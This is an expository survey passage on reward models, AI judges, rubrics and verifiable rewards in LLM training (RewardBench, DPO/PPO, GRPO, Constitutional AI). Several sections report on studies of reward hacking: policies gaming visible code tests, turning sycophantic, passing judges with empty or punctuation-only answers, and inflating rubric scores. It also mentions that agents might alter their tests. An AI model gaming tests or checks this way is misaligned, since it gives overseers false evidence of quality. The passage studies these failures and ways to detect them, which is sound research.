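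Under misspecification, the mix of comparisons matters more than their number. If the three kinds of comparison in Gopalan and colleagues' example were equally common, DPO would set θ to about −0.4 and give B, the best response, 48% of the time. More data in the original proportions would not change the result. With a real dataset, developers can't know which mix their policy needs. Better data is unlikely to prevent vocabulary collapse, which Li and colleagues produced with two very different datasets. The collapse depends mainly on how strongly the loss updates the model and for how long.

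A fixed dataset also cannot cover what the policy starts to write later, even if its pairs are recent. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the models' own answers just before training, but the harmful answers became common only afterwards. Catching them requires sampling from the policy as it changes and having an evaluator judge the samples, which brings back much of what DPO removed.

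## What makes an evaluator good enough to train on, 2024 to 2026

If developers could predict which evaluators will fail, they would not have to train a policy to find out. The usual test is accuracy, or how often an evaluator scores the better of two responses higher. Ordinary preference data is a poor test set because labellers disagree so much. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling on accuracy for the older datasets at 60% to 70%. They therefore built a benchmark from pairs in which one response is better for a reason people can check.

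### RewardBench

The main part of RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model scores the two separately and is correct if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. The prompts cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In hard chat, many of the rejected responses are well-written answers to a slightly different question. In reasoning, a rejected program may differ from the correct one by only a token or two. The safety prompts include dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Older preference test sets form a fifth category, which counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score.

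In mid-2024, ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, had the top score of 89.0%. For lower-ranked models, category scores were more revealing than totals. Starling-RM-34B got 96.9% of ordinary chat pairs right but only 57.2% of the hard ones. UltraRM-13B favoured compliance with almost everything, so it was right on 95% of the harmless requests with alarming words but preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests.

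Scores on RewardBench soon approached the maximum. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a score of 95.0% for INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The developers of the Skywork reward models also found that benchmark data had leaked into their training set, and removed 4,957 preference pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts.

A reward model with a high score could also be swayed by style. RM-Bench, another benchmark from 2024, varies style separately from correctness. In its easy pairs the correct response is more elaborate, and in its hard pairs the wrong one is. ArmoRM and the decontaminated 8-billion-parameter Skywork model both led RewardBench when they came out, but *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that they scored only 55.8% and 49.3% on the hard pairs. A larger Skywork model got 88.9% of the easy pairs right and 42.1% of the hard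 ones, so it must often have chosen the more elaborate response. This weakness is fixable. A later 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on 40 million pairs, scored 93.5% on the hard pairs and 96.0% overall.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench test. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from people's conversations with chatbots and had never been released, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. Most prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%.

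The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A sixth part, called Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strong preferences among the right ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.2 and "brown" 1.0. The order is correct, but the two right answers are 0.8 apart, while "green" beats "brown" by only 0.2. Training on these scores would do more to make the policy always answer "red" than to stop it answering "brown".

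INF-ORM scored 95.0% on the first benchmark but 76.5% on the second. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the second benchmark with 84.1% overall, 96.7% on safety and 66.3% on precise instructions. It still ranked ahead of other well-known evaluators in a comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026), including a 32-billion-parameter language model that grades by written criteria and scored 82.3%.

### What the scores predict

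Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 against two uses of a reward model. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions from seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

The benchmark was a much weaker guide for PPO. The team trained the same policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, against 17 different reward models. The reward models that did worst on the benchmark tended to produce worse policies, but models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of about the same quality, as long as they suited the policy.

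Some high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. They had started from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy was a Tulu model, though both descend from the same pretrained Llama. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model and apply it to their own policy, rather than download the model itself.

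*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the top models on the first RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after RLHF. The top scores were close together by then, and some developers had probably tuned their models to the benchmark.

### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

Part of the explanation is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to responses sampled from the policy for the same prompt.

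Consider a policy with one adjustable number for each response, the logarithm of its relative probability. Without a KL penalty, a training step changes this number in proportion to

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the bracket is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes. Suppose the policy writes three responses equally often, and two evaluators score them as follows.

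| Response | True quality | Accurate evaluator | Rough evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.127 |

The accurate evaluator orders all three pairs correctly, while the rough one reverses A and B. One step of size 1 raises C's probability from 33.3% to 33.4% with the accurate evaluator and to 39.1% with the rough one. Average true quality rises from 0.500 to 0.501 with the accurate evaluator and to 0.541 with the rough one, so the rough evaluator's gain is about 37 times as large.

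Multiplying the accurate evaluator's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, and developers usually put rewards on a standard scale. But a reward model's scores may mostly reflect differences that no longer matter, such as between fluent and broken text, and vary little among the fluent responses the policy writes. Standardising over a broad set of responses would not help with that.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to one over the cube root of the reward variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, if the inaccurate one scores some good response far above all others. In best-of-n sampling, only the ranking of responses matters,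 so a perfect ranking is always the best possible. This would explain why benchmark accuracy predicted the best-of-16 results so much better than the PPO results.

### Testing reward variance

The researchers then trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same prompt. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Their five learned reward models differed in how many training pairs came from the policy itself and how many from UltraFeedback's collection of other models' responses. They also made a second version of the true reward, with smaller gaps between scores but the same ranking of responses. The table shows three of the five learned models and both versions of the true reward.

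| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy's true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only seven reward models, including one the researchers built to demonstrate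 the effect, so the exact values mean little.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given quality with less KL divergence.

In another experiment the team trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4% to 90.9%. The best reward model differed between policies. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own score the most, but true quality did not rise with it, because high variance speeds up training whether or not the reward model favours better outputs.

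A developer should therefore sample responses from the policy, measure how widely the reward model's scores spread, and have people check some of its rankings. The measurement should be repeated during training because the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models often give almost identical scores late in training, when the policy's responses have become more alike. Its method feeds the policy's hidden states to the reward model and updates the model's scoring head throughout training, with an extra term that spreads the scores out. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0% over plain RLOO. However, the new preference pairs consist of the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, so the updates can reinforce its existing rankings but are unlikely to correct them.

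### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

Researchers can test DPO's implicit reward in the same way. On the older preference sets in RewardBench, five DPO models with about 7 billion parameters scored between 48% and 54%, close to guessing. Separate reward models of similar size scored 72% to 75%. The comparison isn't fair because the models had different training data, and some reward models had trained on data from the same collections as the test pairs.

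In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit evaluators from the same language models on the same pairs. The implicit evaluators often did worse on new responses, especially when these were paraphrased or translated. They did about as well as the explicit ones when the subject changed, for instance from general chat to mathematics or code.

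The likely reason is that an implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens. Suppose a policy answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 40%, "Certainly" 10% and "Nope" 10%. Training on a pair in which "Yes" is preferred to "No" raises the score of the token "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. The probability of "Yes" rises to 76%, and "Certainly" and "Nope" both fall to 7% because the four probabilities must add to 100%. Their implicit rewards fall by the same amount, so the evaluator still ranks neither above the other.

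An explicit reward model calculates its score from its hidden state at the end of the response. "Certainly" probably produces a hidden state similar to the one for "Yes", so a change that raises one response's score also raises the other's. In practice, DPO training also changes the hidden states, which can improve the results or, as in likelihood displacement, worsen them.

A competing explanation was that an implicit reward model must be able to write a good response before it can recognise one. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. The implicit reward model learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones even though it could not produce correct routes itself.

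### The case for online reinforcement learning

PPO may outperform DPO both because it has a better evaluator and because it trains on fresh responses from the current policy. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the two methods on dialogue and programming, and PPO did better throughout. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of problems when it could submit ten of 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4% for the previous best, the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. DPO did much worse on these problems. However, the reward for PPO came from running the programs on tests, so the evaluator was unusually reliable. PPO also needed careful settings, including large batches.

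In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained Tulu 2 models with DPO and PPO on the same preference datasets. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and up to 1.2 points in general domains. Better preference data made more difference than the choice of method, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training using the same loss for both and a gold reward model to supply the preferences. Online training reached higher quality at the same KL divergence. Offline training still fell short when the researchers gave it data with wider coverage or better responses, or used larger policies. It produced policies that were better at telling which of two responses was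 preferred but worse at writing responses, which fits the earlier finding that the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward is a poor guide to the quality of a policy's text.

It's puzzling that online training helps when the reward model has learned from the same fixed pairs used in offline training, because sampling more responses and scoring them with that model adds no information about what people want. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that for many tasks, a rule for recognising a good response is simpler than a rule for writing one, so a reward model can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches among all policies. They found that online DPO beat offline DPO at summarising Reddit posts, with the same loss and the same original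 data. The advantage disappeared for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge.

This account explains the weakness of implicit rewards differently from the token-based one, and the route-finding result counts against any simple version of this account. Both may be partly right, because a reward model that relies less on exact wording would also need fewer examples to learn a simple rule.

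### The case for DPO

DPO needs less compute than PPO and has fewer parts that can go wrong, which can determine which method a developer chooses at the largest scales. According to Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters, the company tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta ran several rounds of training, each using new preference data that included responses from the best models of earlier rounds.

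DPO also did respectably in the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before preference training and 60.3 after DPO. With good reward models, PPO reached about the same level, and its best run beat DPO. But the team reported the best checkpoint from PPO runs with a variety of settings, which somewhat favours PPO. The DPO model had learned from preference data that included responses from its own starting policy, so the usual objection that DPO trains on stale data applied less to it.

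DPO's results on fresh pairs depend on the evaluator that labels them. When Meng and colleagues used PairRM, a 400-million-parameter evaluator, to label Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses, DPO raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 40.3%. With the much larger ArmoRM as the labeller, DPO reached 48.2%. Using SimPO instead of DPO added 4 to 6 points with either evaluator.

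### Fresh samples, the evaluator or the loss

The choice of loss seems to matter least, though a bad choice can still ruin a policy, as the cases of vocabulary collapse showed. Tang and colleagues found a gap between online and offline training even with the same loss, and Swamy and colleagues found one with DPO.

The benefits of fresh samples and of a separate evaluator are hard to separate, because nearly every online experiment used a separate reward model to score the new responses. The comparison between PairRM and ArmoRM comes closest to isolating the evaluator's effect, and the 8-point gain from better labels is larger than most reported gaps between PPO and DPO. However, AlpacaEval's judge is also a language model, and it may favour some of the same features in responses as ArmoRM.

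A developer with a good evaluator can therefore probably get most of the benefit by running DPO in several rounds, with new responses and labels each time. PPO has the clearest advantage where the reward is reliable and good responses are rare, as in competition programming. Neither method will correct for an evaluator that misjudges the responses the policy tends to produce.

### Looking for defects before training

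Some of these errors can be found in the reward model before any policy has exploited them. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for them in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. A language model uses sampled responses and their scores to suggest features that the reward model might favour. Other language models rewrite responses to add or remove one feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The most promising candidates go through further rounds of variation.

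On questions about politics, the reward model gave higher rewards to responses with three spaces between words, a pattern found by a search that started from a single response with a typing error. On questions about made-up events, it gave higher rewards to answers that quoted a named official without a source. In a direct test, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means a 93% chance that people prefer the answer with the invented details, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time. The same reward model had scored 84.6% on the factual part of RewardBench 2.

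Some biases appear only with certain prompts, so an average over all prompts can hide them. Turning text into a list added 2.30 to the reward for how-to questions but made almost no difference over a broad mixture of prompts.

In the final test, 10 of 17 candidate biases held up for both the reward model and the judge. Some of these don't look like defects, such as suggesting a mental health professional to a distressed user who believes in a conspiracy theory, or adding a short checklist for reporting bad behaviour. The method finds disagreements between a reward model and Claude, but a person still has to decide which is right.

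Researchers at OpenAI have tried to describe a reward model's preferences as a whole. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write *rubrics*, or lists of grading criteria. A second language model uses each rubric to choose the better response from pairs of responses, and the first receives reward when these choices match the reward model's.

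They did this for two reward models, one trained on choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on choices by experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The first model's rubric ranked concrete results such as code or lists above accuracy, describing them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and included a preference for accepting the user's premise. The second model's rubric penalised made-up details and favoured short refusals without too much apology. Lambert lists excessive apologising among the signs of overoptimisation in early chat models, and at least one reward model had learned to discourage it. A third reward model, for the appearance of web pages, preferred a page with broken buttons because its layout was better.

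Rubrics are easy to read but only approximate. For the ordinary users' reward model, the best rubric matched about 76% of its choices. The researchers had not yet tested whether editing a rubric and training on it would remove the unwanted behaviour. *RewardExplainer* (2026) checks explanations more directly. It edits responses in both directions according to a proposed explanation, measures how the reward model's preference changes, and uses the results to train the explaining model with DPO.

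Cleaning the preference data may not remove every defect, because a reward model inherits some of its biases from the language model it started as. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to "agency", such as ambition and competence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to "communion", such as warmth and friendship. The difference was already present in the pretrained models and persisted through a good deal of preference training.

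People can also manipulate evaluators or preference data deliberately, which gives developers another reason to inspect both.

### Detectors that work during training

Inspecting an evaluator before training can miss errors that only appear once the policy has changed, so some researchers monitor the rewards during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model regularly receives groups of the policy's recent responses, labelled as higher- or lower-scoring. It looks for serious flaws that the higher-scoring responses share and the others lack, and each flaw becomes a new penalty. Its instructions allow it to report none, because penalising real quality would do more harm than missing a flaw.

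Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a small classifier to read the reward model's internal activity and estimate the probability that a high score is deserved. During PPO, they multiply the reward by this probability, raised to a power that sets how strict the detector is. With a power of 1, a reward of 2 and an estimate of 0.1 give a reward of 0.2. (The rewards have to be positive for this to work, since multiplying −2 by 0.1 would raise it to −0.2.)

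The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means writing code to pass the visible tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming | Programs that passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
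| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO with retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO with detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty and the ensemble reduced sycophancy but made the model considerably less helpful, while the detector preserved almost all of the model's helpfulness. The detector also did better than the retrained reward model, and better data can't explain this because both had learned from the same examples of undeserved high scores. A detector trained on one kind of reward hacking also helped against the other kinds.

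These results are much better than those of Wen and colleagues, whose probe for misleading programs used the policy's activity rather than the reward model's. But Beigi's team tested for problems they already knew about, and gaming was still almost five times as common as before RLHF. The detector also stays fixed during PPO, so with enough training a policy might learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates and the detector misses.

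## From human comparisons to AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks, 2022 to 2026

Most of the evaluators described so far learned from people's choices between responses. Since 2022, developers have replaced many of those choices with judgments from language models. In mathematics and programming, they have also used programs that check an answer or run the code. Both methods cost much less than human labels but make mistakes of their own.

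### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. Under one of them, the model should choose the response more likely to come from "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

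The method starts from a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, most of them written by another language model. They then asked the model to criticise each answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. When a user wanted to break into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app. The critique was that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and the revised answer advised against breaking in. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision per prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions together with ordinary helpful answers. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. In large models, revising without a critique worked almost as well.

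The next stage uses AI labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a *feedback model* reads them, labelled A and B, along with one of the principles. The researchers record the probability that the feedback model assigns to each letter. If "A" gets 0.6 and "B" gets 0.2, they rescale these to 75% and 25%, and train the preference model to predict a 75% chance that A is better rather than a certain win. They train the same preference model on the human comparisons for helpfulness, then run reinforcement learning as usual.

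Graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was nearly always almost certain of its choice, and policies trained on its labels gave more extreme responses. Forcing every label into the range from 40% to 60% gave better results. This may be because, under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% implies a reward gap of 4.6, while a label of 60% implies a gap of only 0.4.

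Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful than ones trained on human labels for harm, and the policies were almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained a refusal, whereas the earlier labellers had probably rewarded evasion. Policies trained for too long became overoptimised. They were harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to harmful prompts. The team reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same change would have required collecting new comparisons.

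### Judges that write before they score

A *generative reward model* writes text from which the training program extracts a verdict, instead of producing a number directly. The simplest kind is a general-purpose language model with instructions for judging. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also describes models that write a critique and then output a numerical score, and judges that produce a long chain of reasoning before giving a verdict.

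Evidence is mixed on whether judges become more accurate when they reason in writing, which lets them work out the answer before comparing responses. Step-by-step reasoning clearly improved the larger models' accuracy on the 438 test comparisons that Bai and colleagues used for their constitutional method. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested it on five newer models and found a statistically clear gain for only one, Claude Sonnet 4, whose agreement with people rose by 7.3 percentage points.

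Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared the verdicts of 12 AI judges with human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Asking the judges for written reasons did not consistently make them agree more with people. Judges could also give reasons that fitted a verdict people disagreed with, so a coherent explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

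### Turning a rubric into a reward

A judge can mark each criterion in a rubric separately, and a formula can combine the marks. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with 7.5 criteria on average. The simplest reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

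One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose) for a full correction. The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting too fast is risky. The table scores two invented answers using the rubric for this question and the weights from the experiments. The short one recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of a fast correction. The long one shows the calculation, uses the patient's details, says the condition is severe and needs caution, and then recommends the full 780 mEq.

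| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Long, dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | No | First half only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says that the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | No | Yes |
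| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.49 | 0.38 or 0.51 |

A strict judge gives the dangerous answer 0.38, but a judge that overlooks the second half of the fourth criterion gives it 0.51, higher than the safe answer.

Gunjal and colleagues got better results by giving the judge the whole rubric and having it return a single mark out of ten. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, a policy trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on marks given without a rubric. Training with rubrics written by people worked about as well, at 34.8%. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from the policy learning to write answers that this particular judge marks highly. That can't explain the smaller gains on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice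 science questions.

### Checking answers and running code

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key or run code against tests. Training on the results of these checks is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a model called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to reason at much greater length and increasingly went back to check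 its work.

### Group relative policy optimisation

PPO needs a value network to predict how much reward a response will earn. DeepSeek used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which drops that network. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the policy later gets three out of four right, each correct answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so rare successes and rare failures get the largest advantages. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from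 the prompt.

GRPO then uses PPO's clipped objective to raise or lower the probability of each response. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so when the answer is correct, training also reinforces any mistaken steps that led to it.

When the rewards come from a learned evaluator, GRPO's division by the standard deviation also amplifies small differences between scores. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. This helps when the reward model is accurate but its scores are too close together for the policy to learn quickly. It also amplifies differences that are only noise.

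GRPO also includes a KL penalty, but DeepSeek set its coefficient β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. The penalty can't have done much to keep the policy near its starting point, so training depended almost entirely on the reward being right.

### Why DeepSeek kept reward models out of reasoning

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models to counter this would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline. R1-Zero's training used more than five million responses, at 512 per step, which is far more than anyone could have compared by hand.

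The company documented one example in which the reward from its helpfulness model kept rising while the policy got worse at competition programming. This is good evidence against using a helpfulness model for long, but it does not show how a reward model built to judge reasoning would have performed.

### What automatic checks miss

Most requests have no reference answer to check against, and DeepSeek cites writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. Even on reasoning tasks, an automatic check covers only what it measures. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which kept the language consistent but slightly lowered performance.

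A check on the final answer also gives a correct guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a careful derivation, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

Tests can also pass wrong code. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a policy trained with ordinary PPO gamed the visible tests more than half the time. More tests would catch more of these programs, but a policy acting as an agent, with access to files and tools, may be able to change the tests.

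Automatic checks can also reject correct answers. A program that looks for "0.5" will reject "one half". Developers often have a language model compare the response with the reference answer instead, which means using a learned evaluator again.

### Empty answers that pass

Such a judge has an easy task because it is given the right answer, but it can still fail badly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of generic phrases that introduced a solution but never gave one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had been marking them correct.

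The researchers then tried ten such responses, some only a punctuation mark or a blank space, on several judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%. Larger judges were not always safer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, for example, accepted only 9%. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse.

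Retraining the judge helped. The team kept only the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled these fragments as wrong. After training on them alongside 160,000 ordinary examples, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted none of the ten empty responses on the same questions and still agreed closely with people about ordinary answers. The ten test responses were not in the training data, but many were of the same general kind, so the result is weaker evidence that the judge would resist tricks that look different.

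### Position, length and style

Judges that compare full responses have subtler biases. Soumik measured them with pairs of responses that differed in only one respect, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer version, minus the share in which it chose the other.

| Judge | Preference for formatted text | Preference for the longer version |
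|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting influenced the judges most. Every judge except GPT-4o chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average. This suggests that easier reading alone doesn't explain the judges' preference. The preference for length was less uniform. When the longer version was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

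The order of the responses made almost no difference to these judges in Soumik's test, but Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favoured whichever response came first. The results probably differ because Soumik used two identical responses, for which a tie is the obvious verdict, while the PRIMEAPE pairs contained different responses, which made the verdict less obvious.

In the PRIMEAPE tests, ten of the 12 judges also chose the longer response more often than people did. Judges showed favouritism in nine of the 12 combinations in which they assessed responses from their own family of models. This is a problem for developers who use a model to label its own family's responses, since training would then strengthen whatever habits the judge and the policy share. A majority vote of the best five judges did no better than the best judge alone. Most of these judges now have successors,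 which may be less biased.

### Rubric scores that rise while quality falls

With rubrics, researchers can see exactly which criteria a judge got wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies marked the same responses against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

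This difference mattered much more during training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but the whole panel rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end, the policy trained with the weak judge was mostly learning how to get higher scores from that judge. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's scores for it kept rising. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

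Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example, when it only implied the required point, or when it made a related point instead.

A more serious problem remained even when the judging was good. On medical questions, the panel compared the policy trained with the strong judge with the original model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

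The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. A rubric writer can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. The policy therefore wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and asking the panel about conciseness may have made it harsher on long answers. But AI judges more often err by favouring length, so their preference for the shorter answers is hard to dismiss.

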